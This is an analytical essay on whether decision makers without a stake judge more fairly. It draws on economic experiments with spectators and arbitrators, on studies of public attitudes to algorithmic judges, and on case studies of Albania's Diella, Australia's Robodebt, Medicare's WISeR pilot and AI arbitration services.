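Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, compared a small version of Rawls's veil of ignorance with two kinds of spectator. They recruited 192 students at a German university. In each group, three students started with different amounts of money and a fourth was the spectator. All four proposed how to divide another 180 units of experimental money among the first three, and the researchers carried out one proposal chosen at random.

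In the most unequal round, the three students started with 0, 20 and 100 units. Dividing another 180 units among them as 100, 80 and 0 would leave everyone with 100. The three students knew these figures but did not know which starting amount was their own. If each position was equally likely, a student could expect 100 units on average however she divided the 180, so her choice affected only her risk. If she gave all 180 to the richest position, for example, she would have one chance in three of ending up with 280, and would otherwise have 20 or nothing.

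The spectators received 60 units whatever they decided. Half of them also drew a low, medium or high starting amount, as the other students did, and knew which they had drawn. Aguiar and colleagues call this half impartial spectators, after Adam Smith's idea that a fair judge imagines herself in the position of the people she judges. They call the other half, who all started with the average amount of 40 units, ideal observers.

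Ideal observers chose a completely equal result in 68% of their decisions, compared with 57% for people behind the veil and 54% for impartial spectators. Removing the stake therefore made little difference by itself, since impartial spectators also had no stake. People became clearly more egalitarian only when they had neither a stake nor a place of their own among the rich and poor.

Behind the veil, students who said they liked taking risks proposed less equal divisions, presumably because they hoped to get the largest share. This makes it harder to use a veil to find out what is fair, because risk-takers and cautious people would reach different answers even if neither group knew more about justice.

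The impartial spectators had a different weakness, which was that when they departed from equality, they favoured people in the same position as themselves. Spectators with a low starting amount gave the poorest student about 20 units more than ideal observers did. Those in the middle gave the middle student 18 more, and those at the top gave the richest student 7 more. The evidence is strongest for the low position, and there were only 42 spectators of each kind. The spectators gained nothing from this favouritism, and conflict-of-interest rules, which mostly concern money and relatives, would not have covered it.

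Outsiders are not always more egalitarian. Aguiar and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which they were less so. In a 2005 study, outside umpires were much less averse to inequality than people who imagined living on one of the incomes. In a 2009 study, detached observers were more willing to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich.

### Paying people for their work

In the German experiment the starting amounts were arbitrary, so nobody had earned more than anyone else. In *Equity versus Equality*, Konow, Saijo and Akai (2016) had people earn the money first. They recruited 432 students in Los Angeles and Osaka, some of whom spent six minutes preparing letters for mailing, at $1 or 150 yen a letter. The researchers then pooled the earnings of two workers, usually a fast one and a slow one. In some sessions a spectator on a fixed fee divided the total. In others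 one of the two workers divided it, and his partner was either anonymous or someone he had just met.

The table gives the rule that each decision came closest to.

| Who divided the money | In proportion to work | Equally | Everything to himself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectators | 81% | 19% | not possible |
| Workers with an anonymous partner | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Workers who had met their partner | 45% | 49% | 6% |

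Spectators gave a worker about 9.6 percentage points more of the money for every extra 10 percentage points of the letters that the worker had prepared. When workers divided the money themselves, the increase was 6.7 points if their partner was anonymous and 4.7 points if they had met. Spectators in both Japan and the United States paid people according to their work, contrary to the hypothesis Konow and colleagues tested, that Japanese participants would prefer equal shares and Americans proportional ones.

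They conclude that dividing money in proportion to work is the impartial rule, and that people move towards equal shares as their relationships become more personal. The evidence for this shift is better among partners who had met. On the researchers' fitted lines, people with an anonymous partner took about 44% of the money if they had prepared 30% of the letters, and about 71% if they had prepared 70%. Slow workers therefore took more than they had earned while fast workers gave nothing up, which could be self-interest. Among partners who had met, slow workers also took about 44%, but fast workers took only 63%, giving up money they had earned.

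The same people were less generous to strangers. Before dividing money between themselves, partners who had met decided together how much of a larger pool to keep and how much to give to another pair they never saw. They kept 59% on average, although they had produced only 46% of the total, a figure they hadn't been told. American pairs kept 64% and Japanese pairs 54%. A few minutes' acquaintance and a common interest seem to have created some of the sympathy Madison hoped for, but only within each pair, and the other pair got less money as a result.

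The spectators' rule was not obviously better. Konow and colleagues mention that friends often split a small restaurant bill equally instead of working out who ate what. An outsider who insisted on an exact division would be impartial but would misunderstand how friends share a meal.

Croson and Konow (2007), in *Double Standards*, found that spectators can care more than the people involved, which is evidence against the worry that people with no stake won't care enough to judge properly. One person first divided $10 between himself and another. Then either the recipient or a spectator, who got a separate $20, divided a further $20 between the same two people. Recipients punished a stingy partner, which let them keep more of the $20, but did not reward a generous one, which would have meant giving money away. Spectators did both, and responded more strongly to kindness and unkindness than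 the recipients themselves did.

### A gamble that one worker lost

Konow has proposed that fair rewards depend on the contributions people can control, so workers should get what they earned, and people who differ only in luck should get the same. This principle could explain why the ideal observers in Germany favoured equality while the spectators in Los Angeles and Osaka favoured proportion. The principle is harder to apply when someone chooses to gamble and loses.

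Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, asked 206 American online workers to act as spectators and decide whether to redistribute points between two other workers. Those two had each turned down a guaranteed 140 points, worth $1.40, for an even chance of 400 points or nothing. One had won and the other had lost. Some spectators saw a box for typing how many of the winner's points to give to the loser, including zero. The others first had to tick either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and saw the box only if they ticked the first.

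Both groups had the same outcomes to choose from. But when the question came first, the share who left the loser with nothing rose from 12.3% to 38.0%, the average transfer fell from 169 points to 102, and the share who split the money equally fell from 41.5% to 31.0%.

Telle and Tjøtta suggest several explanations. The extra question may have given people an excuse to avoid an awkward decision, or time to think about it. Ticking "no" also saved a step. Or people may have taken the typing box as a sign that the researchers expected a transfer, and the question as a sign that it was proper to leave the result alone. One answer they quote as a motive for not redistributing is "I don't think it's my right to interfere." This answer expresses a doubt about legitimacy, which is reasonable for a stranger to have about other people's winnings. Someone could have that doubt and still believe that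 an equal split would be fairer.

About 12% of the spectators in the first version gave all 400 points to the loser, which only reversed the inequality, compared with 1% in the second. Hardly any idea of fairness supports this, so some of them may have been careless. They lost nothing by being careless, and the researchers carried out only a few of the choices. Vermeule's warning that a perfectly neutral official may do too little also applies here.

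Changes of wording also affect people who have a stake, as the two researchers point out, but they still make it hard to treat any one set of spectators' choices as the impartial answer.

### Arbitrators who acquire a stake

*From ideals to deals* (Halko and Miettinen, 2017) reports an experiment at the University of Turku in Finland on whether practice at being impartial makes people fairer later. Each round had a rich player with €6, a poor player with nothing, and two arbitrators with a fixed €6 each. All four proposed how to divide another €12 between the rich and poor players. The arbitrators mostly gave the poor player either €6, which splits the new money equally, or €9, which leaves both players with €9 in total. They gained nothing from either division, so they had no temptation to favour themselves, but they still disagreed about which kind of equality was fair.

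The participants then swapped roles. Former arbitrators made proposals that were further from the arbitrators' average of €6.94 than those of players who had never arbitrated. Most of the difference came from the poor players, who proposed €7.43 for themselves if they had never arbitrated and €8.26 if they had. Halko and Miettinen had expected former arbitrators to make fairer proposals, because they had just formed an impartial opinion. They suggest that arbitrating had made people more aware of the case for compensating the poor player, and that those who then became poor used that argument to their own advantage.

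This evidence is fairly weak. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100, and there was no clear change among rich or poor players taken separately. The researchers also began to test for this result only after noticing it in their first 60 participants. And when the two players bargained, with both losing everything if their demands added up to more than €12, rich players who had been arbitrators asked for less than other rich players (€4.72 compared with €5.40).

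People who moved in the other direction, from player to arbitrator, showed no clear bias. Former rich players gave the poor player €7.11 on average, and former poor players gave €6.75. Like the legislators whose sons had passed the draft age, they seem to have stopped favouring a side once they had nothing to gain from it. This is mildly reassuring about regulators who used to work in the industry they regulate, though a few minutes as the rich player in a laboratory is very different from twenty years at a bank.

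### Machines that cannot feel

A program can be more detached than any student, and Aguiar and colleagues compare the dispassionate ideal observer to a machine. But much of the research has found that people don't welcome programs as judges, though they should if they wanted their judges to have no stake and no feelings.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of decisions about driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. In the parole study, 240 people rated how acceptable it was for either a supercomputer or a panel of people to decide which prisoners to release. On a scale from 1 to 5, the computer averaged 1.80 and the panel 3.42. Participants rated the computer's ability to think at 2.73 and its ability to feel things such as pain, fear and guilt at 1.20. Both low ratings helped to explain statistically why they found the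 computer less acceptable.

Like the machines, the human decision makers in these studies had nothing to lose. The people on the parole panel would not go to prison whatever they decided, the doctor in the surgery study would not be paralysed if the operation failed, and the colonel who ordered the drone strike would not be hit by the missile. Participants therefore can't have preferred the humans for having a stake in the decision. They may have wanted someone who knows what suffering is like, or someone who could end up in the prisoner's position one day, but the studies didn't separate these possibilities.

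The evidence that feeling matters is also uneven. Even in a story where the operation succeeded, people found the computer less acceptable than the doctor, by 2.71 to 3.43. Its apparent inability to think helped explain this difference, but its inability to feel did not. In another study, Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions. Participants' ratings of its ability to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95, while its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, an increase that could be due to chance. But 1.95 is still low, and most participants seem not to have believed in the emotions, so the study can't show how they would treat a computer that they thought could really suffer.

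### Error, hearings and reasons

Accuracy made a much bigger difference when people could compare the alternatives directly. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should decide whether to operate on an injured child. When both made successful decisions 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. Most people would evidently accept a computer's decision if it were accurate enough, although more than a quarter still preferred a doctor who would be wrong five times as often.

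A separate group of participants each read about only one decision maker, along with the average success rate for doctors. Raising the decision maker's success rate from 75% to 95% had no clear effect on how acceptable they found either the doctor or the computer. So even a very high success rate may not reassure people about a program unless they have to choose between it and a person.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, studied judges in particular. In September 2020 they asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man called John Smith, who lost his case in every version. Some read that he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, others that he was refused bail, and others that he got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision maker was either a person or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness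 of the procedure from 1 to 7, and rated it 0.47 points lower when the decision maker was an algorithm.

The gap did not clearly differ between the camera and the prison sentence. This is some evidence against the idea that people object to AI judges mainly because a machine can't understand what it is like to lose one's liberty, since deciding whether a lens has a smudge doesn't require that understanding.

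Letting John speak at a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.30 points, and so did a decision whose reasoning people could follow. Both effects held for algorithms as well as human judges, even though John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. If the effects add up, an algorithm that offers a hearing and understandable reasoning would score about 0.14 points higher than a human judge who offers neither. A human judge who offered both would again score higher than the algorithm, but the comparison is still relevant to courts that cannot afford to give everyone a hearing before a person.

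Chen and colleagues also explored why people rated the algorithm as less fair. Doubts about its accuracy and thoroughness seemed to matter more than doubts about whether John had been able to speak or whether the judge had understood his point of view. If so, people's main complaint is about error, and better evidence of accuracy might remove much of it.

Henning and Langenbach studied the effect of giving reasons outside the courts in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*. They asked 4,250 people about decisions on where refugees should live, who should get a daycare place and whom a university should admit. People again thought automated decisions less fair than human ones, but reasons that dealt with the individual case made decisions seem fairer.

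However, people don't always prefer a human decision maker. In *Ruled by robots (2024)*, an online experiment on redistributing income, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person. Fear of human bias was not their main reason, although impartiality is the obvious advantage of having no stake. But when they saw the decisions, they rated the ones made by people more highly. Their ratings depended mostly on how much money they got and on their own ideas of fairness. A government could therefore get different answers depending on whether it asks citizens beforehand who should decide or asks them afterwards how they liked the decision.

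Citizens also disagree about what a program should aim for. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that people are divided over algorithms designed to help marginalised groups, partly because they disagree about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Having no stake does not help a program settle this disagreement, just as it did not help the Finnish arbitrators settle theirs, because somebody has to tell the program whom to help.

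### A person with the final say

Putting a person in charge of automated decisions can make them more acceptable. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation. Sixty-four chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested the same arrangement for bail, sentencing and arbitration in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants still thought machine judges were less fair than human ones. When a person considered the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, the gap disappeared among White and conservative participants, though not among everyone, even if that person barely scrutinised the recommendation.

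If people worried only about mistakes, a reviewer who hardly looks at the case shouldn't reassure them much. Perhaps they wanted somebody responsible for the decision, whom others could question or blame if it went wrong. A reviewer could meet that need without ever risking prison or needing bail. But participants may also have assumed that any person would notice a serious mistake, which is the false comfort van Grunsven warns about. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that nobody can discipline the reviewer or overturn the decision, and telling others that the reviewer never changes a recommendation.

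People may accept a court's power even if that power isn't legitimate. A court could raise its fairness rating by adding a reviewer who approves everything, without protecting defendants any better or giving them more control over who judges them. Courts still have a practical reason to care about these ratings, since people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair.

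### Candidates whose children go to public school

In all these comparisons between people and machines, the human decision makers had no personal stake in the case. To test whether having a stake itself increases trust, researchers have to vary the stake among people. Finger, Gift and Miner did this by asking a national sample of Americans about two imaginary candidates for state office. They randomly varied whether the candidates had children and whether the children went to public or private school.

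People were more likely to vote for candidates with children in public school. They thought these candidates were warmer and expected them to spend more on public services. The preference remained after the researchers accounted for participants' own politics and the party they thought the candidate belonged to. People whose children went to public school found such candidates especially warm.

Voters thus seem to take shared exposure as a sign of commitment. They expected these candidates to support spending on education above all, but also on health, transport and welfare. Having a child at the local public school gives a politician no extra reason to care about transport, so voters were probably considering more than her incentives. They may have taken her choice of school as evidence of her values or of the kind of people she knows.

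Because the candidates were imaginary, the experiment couldn't show whether voters were right. The North Carolina school boards give some reason to fear that a politician will help her own child's school and do little for others. Finger and colleagues expect candidates to advertise their use of public schools once they know that voters like it, which would make such advertising less informative. Actually using the schools would still be a fairly hard signal to fake, since a parent who doubts the local school would have to leave a child there for years.

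A program cannot reassure people by enrolling its own child, but the officials who use it could offer a similar assurance by letting it decide their own tax bills and benefit claims, with the same settings it uses for everyone else.

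## AI and automated systems in public roles

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, named a chatbot called Diella as a minister. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and Rama said it would help to make them completely free of corruption. His argument applies to government purchasing the rule that judges should have no stake in their cases, since a minister with nothing to gain has no reason to favour one company over another.

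When a human official refuses an application, the same person usually makes the decision, earns a salary for it and takes the blame if it was wrong. Automation can divide these roles among people who never meet. We therefore need to ask, for any automated system, who decides, who bears the consequences, who answers for mistakes and who profits.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania had good reason to want a public purchasing system that couldn't be corrupted. Brojka (2026) reports in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that 30 former high officials were prosecuted and 10 convicted in corruption cases, and that Transparency International ranks the country 91st out of 182 for perceived corruption.

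On 18 September, Albania's AI-generated minister, Diella, addressed parliament from two large screens as an avatar in traditional dress. The speech acknowledged that Diella had no citizenship, "but I have no personal ambition or interests either" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes.

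Diella is not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the 16 cabinet members left Diella out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". It adds that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that when journalists asked the president whether the arrangement was constitutional, he stopped short of calling it a ministerial post. Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that the system was not really part of the government.

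A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made any decisions. Diella was still answering users' questions on the government's website. In the autumn of 2026 the government was still describing AI procurement as a plan. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hoped to introduce it by the following autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's press release *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Rama said that decisions would remain human and that the government was ready to start building the new system, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. This is hard to reconcile with a speech published by the Albanian Government, in which he described the move to AI as already "at an advanced stage". Diella apparently awarded no contracts in its first year, so there is no record to judge its honesty by.

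Under the plan, companies would no longer have to collect paperwork to bid. Diella would take their records from more than 40 public registries, and Rama expects this to stop officials from manipulating the documents, according to another speech on the Albanian Government website. Diella would also oversee the technical specifications, the price limits and the evaluation of bids. A human commission would make the final decision using the information Diella provided.

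Taking records directly from registries could prevent some abuses, such as an official pretending to lose a rival bidder's tax certificate. But the most important decisions often come before anyone compares bids. Suppose a health ministry wants ambulances, and the specification requires a turning circle that only one manufacturer's vehicles can achieve. An honest commission would choose that manufacturer, and an auditor would find that the commission had followed the rules. If Diella drafts the specification, anyone who wants to rig the tender will try to influence the people who configure Diella or supply its data.

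Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports these accusations, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone, and authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by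 Organized Crime?* (2026).

Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and the allegations may be false. But they show why a chatbot's lack of interests is a weak guarantee. Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin* points out that the agency runs the government's digital infrastructure, including Diella. Someone who can't bribe the program might still bribe a person who can change it. An honest clerk might notice the change and refuse to go along with it, or at least tell a journalist.

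Brojka points out that corruption can also get in without new bribes. A model trained on past contracts may favour the companies that won them corruptly. It would reproduce the old corruption while making the results look legitimate.

Rama has published figures that weaken the case for a decision maker without interests. The share of procurement procedures in which officials negotiated directly with a company, without advertising the contract, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year. Human officials achieved this under new laws, before AI had any part in awarding contracts. But the figures don't prove that the other 97.6% were honest, because a gang can rig an advertised tender by frightening away other bidders. A program that compared the submitted bids perfectly would not detect that other companies had been scared off.

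If Diella goes wrong, taxpayers and losing bidders will bear the losses. The decree makes Rama responsible, which is clearer than the arrangements for many automated systems. But he was already responsible for the government as a whole, and making him responsible for thousands of tenders a year is a poor substitute for having an official who could lose her job over one of them. The actor Anila Bisha had to sue the government over her complaint that officials had used her face and voice for the avatar without permission, DW reported in February 2026. The government denies misusing them.

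The system may also face weaker rules if a person makes the final decision. DW describes such systems as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, which Albania will have to adopt if it joins, but Brojka notes that a system may fall outside that category if it only does preparatory work that a person later reviews. A government could reassure the public that people make the decisions and use the same fact to avoid the strictest safeguards, even if the commission nearly always accepts what the system has prepared.

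### Robodebt's average fortnight

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to look for people who had received too much in benefits. It compared the income they had reported to the welfare agency with what their employers had reported to the tax office. The central calculation was a division anyone could do by hand, and the scheme used no AI in the modern sense.

Australians on unemployment benefit reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office often knew only what a person had earned over a year or some other long period. Where its total differed from the total the person had reported, and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the scheme assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

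Suppose a man works on a building site for 13 fortnights of the year, earning A$2,000 in each, and is out of work for the other 13. He claims benefit only while out of work, and truthfully reports earning nothing in those fortnights. Averaging spreads his A$26,000 in wages over all 26 fortnights, so he seems to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when he claimed.

Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, suppose he gets A$530 a fortnight, less 60 cents for every dollar he earns above A$200. The scheme would then calculate his debt as

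13 × 0.6 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$6,240.

He was entitled to all of the A$6,890 he received. Under the calculation, he has to repay about nine-tenths of it because he worked for half the year.

Averaging income over the year treated honest people with irregular work as cheats, and it could also miss people who had cheated. If a woman claimed benefit all year and hid A$5,200 she had earned in two fortnights, her average income would be only A$200 a fortnight. The scheme would find no debt, although she had received A$1,060 too much.

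Before the scheme, staff investigated mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. Automation moved that work to the people under suspicion, who might have to find payslips from a job they had left years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Officials would have noticed how often the averages were wrong if they had had to check them with employers, but the new process did not require this.

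In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

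The commission's evidence counts against ignorance as the main explanation for the scheme, though officials who had never lived on benefits or done casual work might well not have realised how misleading an average could be. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain how the scheme was going wrong. From March of that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt.

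Taylor and Carney had nothing to gain from their conclusions, and neither was facing a debt notice. They reached the right answer by reading the files and the law. The officials and ministers who could have stopped the scheme had reason to resist that answer because they had promised the savings in the budget. The commission found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding.

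The appeal system helped individuals without stopping the scheme. Only the tribunal's next level published its decisions, and the government didn't challenge Carney's rulings there, so most of the people who could have used them didn't know about them. The government could cancel one person's debt and still send the same calculation to thousands of others. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people need an impartial second look at automated decisions, with remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. The tribunal could correct only the individual result. The government gave up averaging in November 2019, after a young woman called Deanna Amato took it to the Federal Court.

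Taxpayers bore most of the cost of the mistake, much as they did when members of Congress settled employment claims with public money. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence from the royal commission let the victims' lawyers argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Before that settlement, the commission had calculated that the scheme and related measures cost about A$565 million more than they saved. Private debt collectors had earned commission on what they recovered, and the consultancy PwC had charged more than A$850,000 for a report on the scheme but never delivered it.

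The officials lost much less. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct. He could not penalize those who had left. That year the national anti-corruption body declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, but it reversed its decision in 2025.

Robodebt's software applied the same formula to everyone in the same position, so it wasn't biased in favour of the government in the way a corrupt official might be. But officials chose a formula that saved them work and found large debts, and people who received the letters had no decision maker to question. Abiri calls rule without understandable reasons, a visible author or a real chance of reconsideration "governance by no one". Robodebt did have an author, but it took eight years and a royal commission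 to establish who had known what.

### Medicare's reviewers and the money they save

The officials who ran Robodebt had promised savings but did not receive a share of them. In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a trial in which companies do receive a share of the savings. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers six states and is due to last six years.

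Traditional Medicare had rarely required approval before treatment. In the trial, technology companies use AI and other tools to check requests for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. A doctor may treat a patient without requesting approval, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Medicare pays the company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of its work.

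Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors put on wounds that won't heal, includes real waste. By the government's figures, that spending rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Doctors can buy some of these products at a discount and charge Medicare much more, so the person who recommends the treatment may profit from it. Patients therefore already depended on someone with a private interest in treating them before the trial added someone with a private interest in withholding treatment.

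Opposing interests can sometimes produce fair results. In court, each side pays a lawyer to argue for it, and the judge takes no share of the winnings. But in the Medicare pilot program, the company with a reason to argue against treatment also makes the first decision. Medicare will still hear an appeal if it refuses to pay a claim, but a patient in pain may not be able to wait for one.

A small calculation shows how much the safeguards have to do. Suppose an operation costs $10,000, the company gets 10% of whatever it saves, and one in ten wrongful refusals is later overturned. If a refusal stands, the company earns $1,000. On average, a wrongful refusal therefore earns it

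0.9 × $1,000 = $900,

before any penalty. Since it would pay a penalty only one time in ten, each overturned refusal would have to cost it $9,000 to remove the incentive. A penalty of $2,000 sounds severe, since it is twice the fee, but the company would still gain $700 on average from each wrongful refusal.

The chance of correction matters in this calculation, and Medicare Advantage provides evidence about it. In that programme, private insurers receive a fixed sum for each patient and keep part of what they don't spend. Government inspectors reported in 2022 that 13% of the refusals they sampled were for care that met Medicare's rules. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people appealed only about 12% of refusals in 2023 but won more than 80% of those appeals. People who appeal probably have better cases than most, so we can't infer that 80% of all refusals were wrong. WISeR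 also differs in some ways that protect patients, since doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and Medicare says it will audit the companies' decisions.

Its terms also require a licensed clinician to make any decision that a service does not meet Medicare's rules, so the software can't refuse treatment by itself. How much this protects patients depends on how long the clinicians spend on each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. A clinician may well overrule the software after twenty minutes with a patient's records, but can do little more than sign off on its decision in one second. Clinicians could need the same treatment themselves one day, but that makes little difference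 if they have no time to think about the case.

The clinicians also work for companies that earn more when they refuse more. American courts have long distrusted such incentives for judges. In 1927 the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by an Ohio mayor who had received $12 in costs for convicting the defendant and would have received nothing for acquitting him. In the Monroeville case, the Court ruled that a later trial before a neutral judge did not make up for a biased first one.

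The Court has been more tolerant of private companies in Medicare. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) it allowed insurers to appoint the people who heard certain payment disputes, partly because the insurers paid claims with the government's money and so gained nothing by refusing a claim. That reasoning applies poorly to a company whose income depends on how much spending it prevents.

Medicare could give the companies a stake in being right, for example by paying them according to how often independent doctors agree with their decisions. The doctors would review a random sample of approvals and refusals without knowing what the company had decided. A flat fee for each case would also remove the bias towards refusal, but it would give the company little reason to look for waste, the kind of inactivity Vermeule fears from neutral officials. Paying for accuracy would give the companies that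 reason without rewarding them for denying people care.

### An arbitrator that both sides choose

Patients in the WISeR states did not choose the company that reviews their care. By contrast, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private alternatives to court, offers an AI arbitrator only to people who agree to use it.

The association launched the service in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and lets each side check the summary of its own case. It then drafts a decision based on what it learned from more than 1,500 earlier construction cases. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

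Suppose a builder refuses to pay a supplier $60,000 because the steel arrived late, and an AI system drafts the arbitration award. Both firms have lawyers, both could have insisted on a human arbitrator, and only they will gain or lose from the result. A human arbitrator would have had no stake in the outcome either, since American courts can set aside an award for evident partiality. It is hard to see how either firm is worse off because the system could never be in their position.

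Consent can replace shared vulnerability in this case because it meets the same need. We want judges to share our position partly because we usually can't choose them, so we want some assurance that they won't treat us as a separate class. The builder and the supplier can get that assurance by examining how the system works and refusing to use it if they don't like what they find. The service also has a good reason to be fair to both, because either can refuse.

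This works only if people know what they are consenting to. In 2025 a man asked a federal court in California to set aside an award against him because he believed the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. Whatever the facts of that case, agreeing to have a particular person decide a dispute does not mean agreeing to whatever software that person might use. The association avoids this problem by telling both sides about the AI in advance.

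Many people who accept arbitration have little choice. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated in 2018 that more than 60 million American workers had to take any disputes with their employers to arbitration. Typically, the employer puts an arbitration clause in the job contract, and the applicant can sign it or look for another job. She may not think about the clause until years later, when her employer hasn't paid her overtime.

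Some companies hope to use arbitration agreements to greatly expand AI arbitration. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren describe Arbitrus, a system they are selling that would decide cases without a human arbitrator. They rely on the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes written arbitration agreements enforceable and requires courts to follow the parties' agreed method for appointing an arbitrator. They expect a private "Arbitration State" to draw more and more cases away from public courts.

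The developers of Arbitrus, an AI arbitrator, promise to cut the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000, which would help many people who can't afford to bring a claim. They tested it on 100 invented disputes and found no fabricated material or incomplete answers, and only two sources that did not support the points they were cited for. These results suggest that its opinions were complete and mostly well sourced. But such an opinion can still favour the wrong side. Volokh's imaginary AI judge, for example, wrote nearly equally persuasive drafts for opposing sides.

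If only the employer chooses the arbitration service, the service has less reason to be fair to both sides. Suppose two AI services are equally accurate overall, but one makes most of its mistakes in favour of employers and the other in favour of workers. A large employer with thousands of contracts can compare their records and choose the first, while each worker sees only her own result and will probably use the service only once. Employers' choices would gradually favour the service whose mistakes suit them, even without bribery or a deliberately unfair design.

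Agreeing to arbitration makes decisions harder to correct. American courts can set aside an award for fraud, partiality or a serious abuse of procedure, but usually not because the arbitrator misunderstood the facts or the law. Two companies may sensibly accept that risk to save time. A worker who agrees to it gives up a judge whose rulings a higher court can review, and her case goes instead to a decision maker whose owner depends on her employer for business.

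Consent can't justify most public power in the same way. A defendant cannot refuse the criminal courts and go elsewhere, and an unemployed man can't choose which government calculates his benefit. A state could offer him an AI decision alongside any right to a human one. But if a human decision takes nine months and he needs to pay his rent on Friday, choosing the AI is very weak evidence that he accepts its authority.

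### Who benefits from a system without interests

The table compares the planned version of Diella with the three systems that people have used.

| System | Who decides | Who bears the result | Who answers for it | Who profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diella | A commission, using what the system prepares | Bidders and taxpayers | The prime minister, by decree | Winning bidders, and anyone who can influence the system |
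| Robodebt | Officials who set the formula | People on benefits, then taxpayers | Mostly the state, years later | At first the budget, and debt collectors |
| WISeR | The companies' software and clinicians | Patients, doctors and taxpayers | The companies, to Medicare | The companies, when spending falls |
| AI arbitrator | A human, using an AI draft | Two firms that agreed to it | The arbitrator, with limited review by courts | The association, and the firms if it saves them money |

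The programs don't want money or promotion (whether an AI system could have interests of its own is a separate matter), but each can be shaped by other people's interests through some part of its design or use: the choice of formula in Robodebt, the contract in WISeR, the choice of provider in arbitration, and possibly the specifications and data in Albania. It therefore means little to call a system disinterested without knowing who controls these things and what they stand to gain.

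Conflict-of-interest rules mostly apply to the person who signs the decision. If Diella begins to evaluate tenders, commission members may have to declare which companies their relatives own, but an engineer who adjusts how the system scores bids may have more influence than any of them. The rules should also cover the engineer, and the engineer's employer if it bids for government work. Tirana Times reports that AKSHI's contractors have had very high profit margins, so people have a lot to gain from influencing AKSHI's systems.

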